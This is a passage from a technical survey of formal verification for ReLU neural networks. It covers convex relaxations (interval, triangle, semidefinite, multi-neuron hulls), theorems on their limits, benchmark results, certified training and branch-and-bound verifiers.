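The same is true for every maximum-cut network, so optimising over the joint hull is NP-hard in general. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes methods that require less computation. They compute the joint hull for a small group of neurons and use triangle relaxations for the rest.

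In the triangle network, one such group consists of the neurons with inputs x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁. These inputs add up to 0, so their positive parts add up to half the sum of their absolute values, which is g/2 and therefore at most 1. The three separate triangles allow a sum of 1.5. Using the joint hull for this group and triangles for the other three neurons gives a bound of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which proves g ≤ 2.7. Using a second joint hull for the other three lowers the bound to 2.

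The differences are similar on larger graphs. The second column of numbers is for a complete graph with 100 vertices, which has 4,950 edges and a maximum cut of 2,500.

| Relaxation | Bound for the triangle | Bound for 100 vertices | Proves g ≤ 2.7 on the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 6 | 9,900 | no |
| Linear program, or backward propagation | 3 | 4,950 | no |
| Semidefinite program | 2.598 | about 3,518 | yes |
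| Joint hull of the layer | 2 | 2,500 | yes |

### Semidefinite bounds inside backward propagation

SDP-CROWN combines the speed of backward propagation with some of the links between neurons that the semidefinite relaxation captures. It handles perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the input region is a ball instead of a box. Ordinary CROWN chooses its lines on the smallest box that contains the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the lines have to be valid for perturbations much larger than the permitted ones.

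Take 100 ReLUs whose inputs d₁, …, d₁₀₀ form a vector of length at most 1. The sum of their outputs is at most 10, which it reaches when every input is 0.1. Each input on its own can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the secants give

Σ ReLU(dᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ dᵢ + 50.

On the ball, Σ dᵢ is at most 10, so this bound is 55. But ReLU(d) = (d + |d|)/2, and the absolute values of the 100 entries of a vector in the ball add up to at most √100 = 10. The constant can therefore be 5 instead of 50, which lowers the bound to 10, the exact maximum.

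SDP-CROWN does this in general. It keeps the slopes from α-CROWN and uses the dual of a small semidefinite program to compute a better constant term. The formula for this term has one adjustable parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program has on the order of n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. Any positive value of the parameter gives a valid bound, just as any permitted slope does.

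Chiu, Chen and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons. It proved robustness for 63.5% of the images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN, and took 73 seconds per image. Part of this difference arises because α-CROWN handles Euclidean balls poorly. A simpler method, which multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch distances, proved robustness for 47.5% of the images in almost no time.

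That simple method did well because the network's training had kept those limits small, and the same training also helps SDP-CROWN. At each layer, SDP-CROWN needs an ellipsoid that contains all the possible neuron inputs, and it uses only ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. But a weight matrix usually turns an ellipsoid's axes away from those directions. For example, an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 0.1, turned by 45 degrees, just fits inside a circle of radius 1, which is ten times as wide as the ellipse in the ellipse's narrow direction.

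Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, avoid this loss by keeping the turned shape as it is. They also optimise the slopes and the constant term together, since the best slopes for a box are not always the best for a smaller region. The exact calculation would require large matrices to be positive semidefinite. They use a test that takes less computation, requiring each diagonal entry, after rescaling, to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every symmetric matrix that passes is positive semidefinite, so the bounds remain valid, though they can be looser than the exact ones. On five image classifiers trained without limits on how much they stretch distances, the share of images proved robust was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods.

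## Theorems on what convex relaxations cannot prove

Tighter relaxations prove more networks safe, but two kinds of theorem limit what relaxations can prove. The first kind comes from complexity theory. A relaxation that computed the exact maximum of every network in polynomial time would also solve verification, which is NP-hard, so no such relaxation exists unless P = NP. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than verifying the network.

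Expressiveness theorems, the second kind, concern which bounds a family of relaxations can produce. They hold whether or not P equals NP and however long the computation runs, but each applies only to its own family. The two limits can affect different networks. A maximum-cut network has one hidden layer, and the joint hull of that layer gives the exact maximum, so the only obstacle is computation time. With two hidden layers, the hulls of the separate layers can give an inexact bound even if they could be computed instantly.

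### The single-neuron barrier

No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can improve on the linear program over all triangles, whose bound on the triangle network is 3.

One might hope to do better by taking the dual of the original nonconvex problem, without relaxing it first. Treat each neuron's input d as a separate variable between −1 and 1, linked to the network's inputs by the equation d = xᵢ − xⱼ. Then add ½(xᵢ − xⱼ − d) to the objective for each neuron. This changes nothing where the equation holds, so the maximum with the equations dropped is still an upper bound. The x terms of opposite neurons cancel, and each neuron contributes

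ReLU(d) − d/2 = |d|/2 ≤ ½.

The bound for six neurons is again 3, and other multipliers do not lower it. If μ replaces ½, a neuron's term is 1 − μ at d = 1 and μ at d = −1, so its maximum is at least ½, and the x terms are zero when all inputs are equal.

Salman and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The multipliers split the problem into a separate one for each neuron, which is to maximise a linear function of the neuron's input and output over the ReLU graph. A linear function has the same maximum over the graph as over the triangle, so the dual of the nonconvex problem gives the same bound as the linear program. Their theorem also covers other activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh.

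The barrier does not apply to methods that link neurons to one another, such as the semidefinite relaxation that gave the bound of 2.598. It also applies to a fixed network, and a different network that computes the same function may be easier to bound.

### The maximum of two inputs

Rewriting a network can make a large difference. Consider the function that returns x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when x is lower and 1 when x is higher. Two networks that compute it are

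ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output between −1 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1, which is exact. In the second network, the inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one cuts off everything above 1.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions can be computed by at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box. They started with functions of one input made of finitely many linear pieces. Interval arithmetic can exactly bound some network for every such function that never decreases, because these functions are sums of clipped pieces like the one above. It cannot do this for any network that computes |x|, as Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022. The triangle relaxation also works for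 every convex function of this kind, including |x|. With the joint hull of a layer, a network with one hidden layer is enough for every function of this kind, convex or not.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, max(x₁, x₂). The obvious network is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the secant bounds the ReLU by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every ReLU network for this function has the same defect on some box:

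1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ therefore has a neighbourhood in which every neuron either keeps its sign or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. On a small enough box around that point, even interval arithmetic recognises the neurons that keep their sign, and these are linear there.
3. The other neurons all switch on the same line. The network can therefore be collapsed, without loosening its triangle bounds, into the form b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
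4. Only x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has this form and computes the maximum. On a square box with sides of length s, its upper bound is too high by s/2.

The failure is striking because this function is convex and never decreases as either input grows, so evaluating it once, at the corner of a box where both inputs are largest, gives its exact maximum over the box.

However, the theorem rules out only perfect accuracy. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had shown in 2020 that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and for which interval arithmetic gives bounds accurate to within ε on every box. The difficulty is finding such a network and keeping it small.

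### Relaxing several neurons together

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced the first multi-neuron relaxation, k-ReLU, in 2019. It jointly relaxes groups of at most k unstable neurons. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. For x between −1 and 1, relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle allows the first to output ½ and the second to output 0 at x = 0, so the upper bound is ½. The joint convex hull of the two neurons forces their outputs to be equal, so the bound is 0. PRIMA, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2022, approximates such hulls to reduce the computation.

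k-ReLU does not improve the bound of 1.5 on max(x₁, x₂) for any k, because the usual network has only one unstable neuron. The constraints describe that neuron's output in terms of the difference x₁ − x₂ and ignore the separate values of x₁ and x₂.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues keep those values. They still relax one ReLU at a time, but they take the convex hull over all the neuron's inputs instead of over their weighted sum. For z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, the upper constraints become

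z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ 1 − x₂.

The second gives the exact bound x₂ + z ≤ 1. Mao and colleagues show that hulls of this type also give exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs, when that maximum is computed as a chain of two-input maxima.

The hull's improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Let n be even and let z = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2), with every input between 0 and 1. At a corner of the box where half the inputs are 1, the ReLU's argument is 0, but the triangle allows z to be as large as n/4. The hull allows only the true value, 0, because a corner of a box is not an average of any other points in the box.

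Describing this hull can take up to about 5 × 10³⁰ inequalities for a neuron with 100 inputs. But separating a point from the hull takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so the ellipsoid method can optimise over the hull in polynomial time.

This method does not improve the bound on the triangle network. For each edge, zᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ and zⱼᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ, so zᵢⱼ and zⱼᵢ can still add up to 1, and all three pairs do so at the centre of the cube. The bound stays at 3 because the method does not capture how the three edges constrain one another.

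### A network that defeats the hull of every layer

The strongest relaxation that works layer by layer uses the joint hull of every layer, but Mao and colleagues prove that even this is incomplete. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

Four more ReLUs compute the output, |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

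The true minimum is 1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 2 − (u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1. If either is 0, its term alone contributes 1. The network reaches this minimum at (u₁, u₂) = (1, 0), for example.

The relaxation allows a lower value. The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). The hull therefore contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces (1, 1), but the constraints on the second hidden layer cannot exclude it, because they relate u₁ and u₂ only to later values and must allow every point that the first layer's relaxation allows. The output is a sum of ReLUs and cannot be negative, so the relaxed lower bound is exactly 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove the true claim that the output is always at least 0.5.

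The error has no upper limit. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 and leaves the relaxed bound at 0. Mao and colleagues show that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the network's true range of outputs. A simplified version of their construction is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)),

which outputs 0 for every x between −1 and 1. In the first hidden layer, the values of ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x) are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 2) at x = −1. Their midpoint, (0.5, 1), gives an output of 0.5, so the relaxation reports a range of outputs for a network that has only one.

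A network with one hidden layer and an affine output avoids this problem, because the false points in a hull never change the minimum or maximum of an affine function. In the two-input example, the second hidden layer makes the output V-shaped in each of u₁ and u₂, and the point where both V's are lowest is a false point. However, networks with one hidden layer cannot compute every piecewise linear function of two or more inputs.

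| Relaxation | Upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) | Upper bound on the triangle network | Lower bound on the two-input example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Triangles | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Each ReLU with all its inputs | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Joint hull of each layer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| True value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### Hulls of several layers

A hull that covers several consecutive layers at once can exclude more false points. If it covers the whole network, it is exact. Mao and colleagues proved that covering a smaller fixed fraction of the layers, such as 90%, is not always enough.

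The proof pads the network with extra layers between its two hidden layers. Each affine map and each ReLU step counts as a layer, so the two-input example has five. Since u₁ and u₂ are never negative, further ReLU layers can pass them on unchanged. Adding 56 such layers, counted in the same way, brings the total to 61, and 90% of that, rounded down, is 54. No block of 54 consecutive layers then contains parts of both original hidden layers.

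No block rules out the false point (1, 1). If a block begins before u₁ and u₂ are computed, its hull must include the average of two real runs of the network, which gives (1, 1). A later block can start from (1, 1) and compute everything after it correctly, so the relaxed bound is still 0. Mao and colleagues extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks, which cannot copy values exactly, by building layers that preserve two real points and their midpoint.

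A verifier could delete the padding, so this network would not be a problem in practice. The theorem shows that no fixed fraction works for every network, but it gives little information about how often trained networks cause such errors.

Mao and colleagues are too broad in concluding that their "universal convex barrier" essentially rules out complete verifiers based only on convex relaxations. The completely positive program for ReLU verification is convex, and it is exact because a single matrix links all the layers. Its limitation is the time needed to solve it, since the problem is NP-hard.

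### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any network f and any convex polytope of inputs, some other network computes the same outputs on that polytope and has exact layer-by-layer bounds. One way to build it is to clip the output. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f on the polytope, the new network is

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)).

This equals f wherever f is between m and M, and no relaxation that keeps each ReLU's output within the correct interval can give it bounds outside that range. In the two-input example, m is 1 and M is 2, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 1.

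Clipping adds only two neurons, but it requires m and M, which are what the verifier is meant to compute. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable network exists without giving a useful way to construct it. Mao and colleagues also describe adding neurons that copy the inputs into every hidden layer. This alone would not fix the two-input example, because the hull would still contain the average of the two real runs, which has inputs (−1, 0) and (u₁, u₂) = (1, 1).

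They contrast the theorem with single-neuron relaxations, which cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes max(x₁, x₂). But that result, from Baader and colleagues, requires exact bounds on every box, while the rewriting theorem fixes one region in advance. On a fixed region, clipping makes interval arithmetic exact too. The better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations is that they give exact bounds for the ordinary network for the maximum, without the answer being known beforehand.

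### Splitting the input region

The verifier also regains exactness if it splits the input set into convex pieces whose images remain convex at every layer. Taking the convex hull at each layer then adds no points that the network cannot reach, and the smallest of the minima over the pieces is the true minimum.

Three pieces are enough for the two-input example. On the first, u₂ is 0 and u₁ runs from 0 to 2. On the second, u₁ is 0 and u₂ runs from 0 to 2. On the third, both ReLUs in the first hidden layer are active, and (u₁, u₂) fills the triangle where u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The minimum on each piece is 1. Splitting until every neuron in the network is stable would take six pieces, because u₁ − 1 and u₂ − 1 can also change sign.

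Mao and colleagues prove that the layer-by-layer hull never needs more pieces than a method that relaxes neurons separately and keeps splitting until all of them are stable. They describe the hull's number as strictly lower, but their proof allows the two numbers to be equal. For the maximum of d inputs, the hull needs no splitting, while they show that the single-neuron method needs 2^(d−1) pieces, or 524,288 for d = 20. A single-neuron method can sometimes stop before all neurons are stable, for example when it minimises an input-convex network.

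Using fewer pieces does not always save time, because the verifier has to find pieces that stay convex and compute a hull for every layer on each one, which can itself be intractable. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm for this to future work. In the worst case, the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

With interval arithmetic, no finite number of boxes gives the exact maximum of x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) on the unit square. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) has some lowest value p < 1 for x₁, so its upper bound is 1 + (1 − p), which is above the true maximum of 1. But verification rarely requires the exact maximum. To prove that the output is at most 1.1, a verifier can divide the square into 100 boxes with sides of 0.1 and use interval arithmetic to prove the bound on each one.

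## Experiments that measure the gap left by relaxations

The barrier theorems show that relaxations can fail, but not how often they fail on trained networks. Experiments measure this by counting the images around which a relaxation proves a network robust, and comparing that count with an exact verifier's or with the number of images on which an attack fails.

An attack is a search for a permitted change that makes the network misclassify an image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and then brings it back into the permitted region. If the attack succeeds, the network is not robust around that image. Because an attack can miss a change that exists, the number of images on which it fails is only an upper limit on the number that a sound verifier can prove robust.

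### The best single-neuron relaxation

In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured the gap for the linear program over all triangles, the tightest single-neuron relaxation. They solved about 100 million linear programs, which took 22 CPU-years.

Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most ε. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons in three ways:

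- Ordinary training fits the network to unchanged images.
- Adversarial training fits it to images that an attack has altered.
- Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the network's loss over all permitted changes, and lowers that bound.

The table gives the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after the worst permitted change. The exact verifier ran for up to an hour per image. Where it ran out of time on some images, the table gives a range that contains the true error.

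| Training | ε | Error on unchanged images | Robust error, exact verifier | Upper bound, linear program | Upper bound, fast backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
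| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For at least 27% of the test set, the adversarially trained network was robust at ε = 0.1 but the linear program could not prove it. The figure could be as high as 45%, because the exact verifier did not settle 18% of the images. After certified training, the gap was less than 3 percentage points, and the exact verifier settled every image.

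The second row gives much less information about the relaxation, because the exact verifier left 41% of the images unsettled. The linear program's bound could be anywhere from 4 to 45 points too high. An attack does not resolve this uncertainty, since attacks also miss some failures. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the attack found errors on 11.51% of the images, and the exact verifier found them on at least 14.36%.

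In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness with the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, these averaged 0.019 and 0.053 after ordinary training, 0.086 and 0.155 after adversarial training, and 0.161 and 0.227 after certified training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training raised the provable ε more than eightfold and reduced the ratio of the attack ε to the provable ε from about 2.8 to 1.4.

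The gap grew with depth. For adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the provable radius was typically 33% below the radius found by the attack with two hidden layers and 64% below it with nine. Untrained networks with random weights also had large gaps.

The effect of training was less clear on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the small convolutional network, the typical gap was 44% after ordinary training, 25% after adversarial training and 43% after certified training. On the wider networks, the ranking of the three training methods changed from one size to the next. These radii come from only ten images per dataset, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

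### What tighter relaxations gain

In 2020, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested two forms of their relaxation, which takes the convex hull over all of a neuron's inputs. The stronger form solves the linear program over all triangles, then runs three rounds in which it adds the hull inequality that the solution violates most at each neuron and solves again.

The faster form avoids linear programs. It runs an ordinary backward pass, then a forward pass to recover the neuron values that attain the relaxed bound. Where those values violate a hull inequality, that inequality replaces the neuron's upper line, and a second backward pass computes a new bound.

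They used the first 1,000 test images and left out those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image for three of their seven networks.

| Method | MNIST, nine layers of 200, ordinary training, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, convolutional, certified training, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarial training, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
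| Backward pass | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Backward pass with hull inequalities | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Linear program over triangles | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| Linear program with hull inequalities | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| Images that survived the attack | 911 | 831 | 482 |

The faster form proved more than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks, and on the first it took about a fiftieth of the time. A verifier can therefore prove more by using one well-chosen inequality per neuron than by solving a looser problem exactly.

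The results in the table also depend heavily on the network. The triangle linear program proved robustness for 34% of the surviving images on the first network and 89% on the second, so a study that used only the second would have found little wrong with the single-neuron relaxation.

The stronger form also verified more images than a verifier based on k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of neurons jointly, on five of the seven networks. The running times for that verifier come from a different study, so the speeds cannot be compared fairly.

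#### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Computing joint constraints on every group of neurons can leave too little time for the rest of the proof. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. To choose the neurons, they adapt a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. A group of two gives 4 combinations to bound, and a group of three gives 20.

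For each combination, the method first finds a valid bound from the separate relaxations. It then bounds the combination again for every choice of active and inactive states and keeps the weakest of these bounds, which is valid whatever the states are.

They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, to run before any splitting. Each of the 344 queries had a limit of 235 minutes.

| First step in Marabou | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
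|---|---|---|
| Backward pass only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Each version's average time covers only the queries it solved, so the averages are not directly comparable. On one network, the new version averaged 1,321 seconds over 29 queries and the ordinary version averaged 16 seconds over 26. The three extra queries could account for the whole difference, since each could have taken almost four hours.

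Much of the overall gain came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. For four of the six networks, all the queries concerned the same MNIST image, with different rival classes and perturbation sizes. Most of the six used leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative input instead of outputting zero, and none was an ordinary ReLU network. The experiment is good evidence that selecting neurons beats treating them all, but it gives little indication of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

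#### Semidefinite bounds

The newest results on semidefinite methods concern input changes of limited Euclidean length. Chiu and colleagues developed an affine-image version of SDP-CROWN that keeps the rotated shape of each layer's input region. They compared it with an attack and earlier verifiers on 14 networks, nine of which were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small.

On the nine networks, the share of images that the method proved robust was 0.5 to 7 percentage points below the share that survived the attack. On the other five, the gap was 8 to 29 points. Also splitting the problem into cases reduced the gap to at most 2 points on the nine networks and at most 14.5 points on the other five.

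One of the five was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of length up to 32/255:

| Method | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8 s |
| BICCOS, with splitting and cutting planes | 13.5% | 123 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 39.5% | 25 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with splitting | 49% | 49 s |
| Survived the attack | 63.5% | |

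Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that remove false points from a relaxation, like the hull inequalities above. Here they added only one point to what splitting alone could prove. But linear relaxations handle Euclidean balls poorly, so semidefinite bounds may not have the same advantage when each pixel can change independently.

Chiu and colleagues also tested their method with parts switched off. On networks without the special training, optimising the slopes tightened the bounds, and keeping the turned shape tightened them further. On the networks with small Lipschitz constants, these variants gave almost the same results because the simpler shapes already fitted well.

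Zhang and colleagues found that their two-column method for the doubly nonnegative relaxation consistently gave tighter bounds than the standard semidefinite program.

### Solving the same relaxation faster

A convex relaxation may still be slow to solve because of the algorithm. In 2020, Bunel, Hinder and colleagues sped up the solution by reformulating the relaxation as a nonconvex problem in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*.

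In the triangle relaxation, each neuron's output z is between a lower limit, ReLU(d), and an upper limit, the secant at d. It is therefore a weighted average of the two:

z = (1 − θ) · lower + θ · upper, with 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1.

Bunel and colleagues treat θ as the variable instead of z. Given the inputs and the θ's, the formula determines every z, one layer at a time. If the set of allowed inputs is a box, the only remaining constraints are intervals, so an algorithm can take a gradient step and then clip each variable to its interval.

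The new problem is not convex, because θ multiplies limits that depend on earlier variables. But every solution of either problem corresponds to a solution of the other with the same value, so the two have the same optimum.

For the triangle network, the procedure starts at the centre of the cube, with every θ equal to ½. Each neuron's limits are 0 and ½, so its output is ¼ and the sum is 1.5. Raising any θ raises the sum, and one large enough gradient step takes them all to 1, where the sum is 3, the optimum of the linear program. If every θ stays at 0 instead, the formula gives the network's real output, and the same procedure becomes an ordinary attack.

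The new problem can have local optima that are not global, but only where a neuron's two limits meet. Suppose we want to minimise z, where s is between −1 and 1 and z is between s² − 1 and 1 − s². The new objective is (1 − 2θ)(s² − 1), which has its minimum of −1 at s = 0 and θ = 0. At s = 1 both limits are 0, so z is 0 whatever θ is. If θ is above ½ there, moving s slightly inwards raises the objective, so gradient descent gets stuck. Setting θ to 0 leaves z unchanged but lets the next step reduce it.

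Bunel and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm with such corrections always reaches the global optimum, although the guaranteed bound on the number of steps can be very large. In their experiments, the simple version did not need the corrections.

#### Why the new form is faster

The new form is faster because each gradient can carry information through many constraints at once. One example is maximising xₙ subject to x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ x₁ and so on up to xₙ ≤ xₙ₋₁, with every variable at least −1. Starting from zero, standard gradient-based methods need at least n − 1 iterations before x₁ moves, because each iteration passes information along only one constraint. In the new form, a single gradient takes account of the whole chain, so one step from zero can reach the optimum.

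General-purpose solvers that use second derivatives avoid the long wait, but they must factorise large matrices, which is slow for networks with densely connected layers. The gradients of the new form also supply dual multipliers, so each step gives a valid bound, and the algorithm can stop when this bound is close enough to the best value found.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 hidden neurons, the method took 0.09 seconds and gave an average bound of 5.68, where lower is better. A general-purpose solver took 43 seconds to reach 5.64. A specialised method for the same relaxation stopped after 0.35 seconds with a bound of 13.7.

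On a network with about 47,000 hidden neurons, the new method took 0.18 seconds and bounded an attack's possible gain at about 1.5 million, while the specialised method took 1.1 seconds and gave a bound of about 1.6 million. Both bounds are far too loose to prove robustness. A faster algorithm makes a relaxation practical on larger networks but cannot make it tighter.

### Certified training

Two networks can classify images about equally well but differ greatly in how tightly a relaxation bounds them. Certified training searches for weights that give a good bound. The bound is a function of the weights, so a computer can calculate its gradient and lower it the same way it lowers the ordinary training loss.

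The relaxation used in training does not have to be tight on other networks. Salman and colleagues cite 2018 work by Sven Gowal and others, who trained with interval arithmetic, the loosest of the common methods, and after careful tuning achieved the best certified accuracy at the time.

The cost is lower accuracy on unchanged images, and it rises with ε. The two-layer MNIST network of Salman and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 97.95% after ordinary training. Certified training at four values of ε gave these results:

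| ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, exact verifier | Certified accuracy, fast backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.91% | 85.55% | 81.68% |
| 0.2 | 84.28% | 63.67% | 58.33% |
| 0.3 | 60.78% | 40.15% | 33.15% |
| 0.4 | 32.03% | 16.83% | 12.11% |

At ε = 0.1, the network lost less than one point of ordinary accuracy compared with adversarial training, and the exact verifier could prove 85.55% of images robust, up from 65.63%. At ε = 0.3, the network misclassified almost four in ten unchanged images, so its tight bounds were of little use.

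Those figures are from 2019 and a very small network, and they overstate how much is lost with larger ones. The convolutional MNIST network that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested at ε = 0.3 was also trained with a certified method, but a different one. Using a linear program with hull inequalities, they proved the network robust for 771 of the first 1,000 test images, almost twice the share for the small network.

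Keeping a network's Lipschitz constant small during training has a similar effect. On the nine networks trained this way, Chiu and colleagues proved robustness for 29% to 77.5% of the images just by multiplying together the Lipschitz bounds for each layer, usually in well under a second. The same calculation did not prove robustness for any image on the other five networks.

Easier proofs can come with less actual robustness. On CIFAR-10, one network with a small Lipschitz constant survived the attack on 59.5% of the images when changes had length at most 24/255, and the best method proved robustness for 58%. The adversarially trained network in the table above survived on 63.5% even when changes could be as long as 32/255, but the best method proved robustness for only 49%. The two networks may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

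## Complete verification by branch and bound, and the competition record

A gradient attack can prove a network unsafe and a convex relaxation can prove it safe, but often neither succeeds. Complete verifiers use both, and when both fail they split the problem into smaller ones and try again. This can take exponential time, but the best verifier in the field's 2026 competition settled 94% of 3,373 problems, mostly within seconds or minutes.

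### Gradient attacks

On the triangle network, a gradient attack that starts at (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) follows the slope (−2, 2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0, 0.9, 0.4), where the output is 1.8. The second step, clipped to the cube, leads to (0, 1, 0.4), where the output is 2. Further steps do not raise it.

If the threshold were 1.9, the second step would have found a witness. With a threshold of 2.7 the attack finds none, but that doesn't prove the rest of the cube has none, because each slope describes the output only near one point. On the square network, for example, an attack that gets stuck at an output of 2 misses every violation of g ≤ 3, although the maximum is 4. Starting from many random inputs makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

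*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 test problems whose designers hid some violations from gradient attacks. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45 violations in this set. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that searches for violations only by gradient attack, found none.

### The algorithm

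A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then works as follows:

1. Run an attack on the whole region. If it finds an input with an output above τ, return "unsafe" and that input.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a relaxed upper bound on the output over its region.
3. If the bound is at most τ, the subproblem is finished.
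4. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the relaxation reached its maximum. If the output is above τ, return "unsafe". If not, split the region into two parts that together cover it, and add both to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2. When the list is empty, return "safe".

The answer "safe" is sound because the finished regions together cover the original one, and each has a valid bound of at most τ.

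The verifier can split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input. This makes the neuron stable in each part, which removes its relaxation gap. Once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, the linear program is exact, so the search always ends.

### Eleven nodes for the triangle network

A single split on the order of two inputs fixes both ReLUs of their pair. If the verifier uses the linear relaxation and keeps the initial limits of −1 and 1 for every other neuron, a pair whose order is known contributes exactly the difference between its inputs, and any other pair contributes up to 1.

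| Order imposed | Upper bound on the output | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | split on x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ − x₂) + 2 | 3 | split on x₂ and x₃ |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ | (x₁ − x₃) + 1 | 2 | finished |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₃ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ + x₃ − 2x₂) + 1 | 3 | split on x₁ and x₃ |
| x₁ ≥ x₃ ≥ x₂ | 2(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | finished |
| x₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2(x₃ − x₂) | 2 | finished |

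The half with x₁ ≤ x₂ is a mirror image and adds five nodes, so the tree has 11 nodes. Its six leaves, one for each ordering of the inputs, all have a bound of 2, which proves g ≤ 2.7.

Only the splits after the first lower the bound. Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to choose splits, because the trees can become enormous. A tighter relaxation also makes the tree smaller, although each node then takes longer. With the semidefinite bound of 2.598, verification of the triangle network would finish at the root, without any splits.

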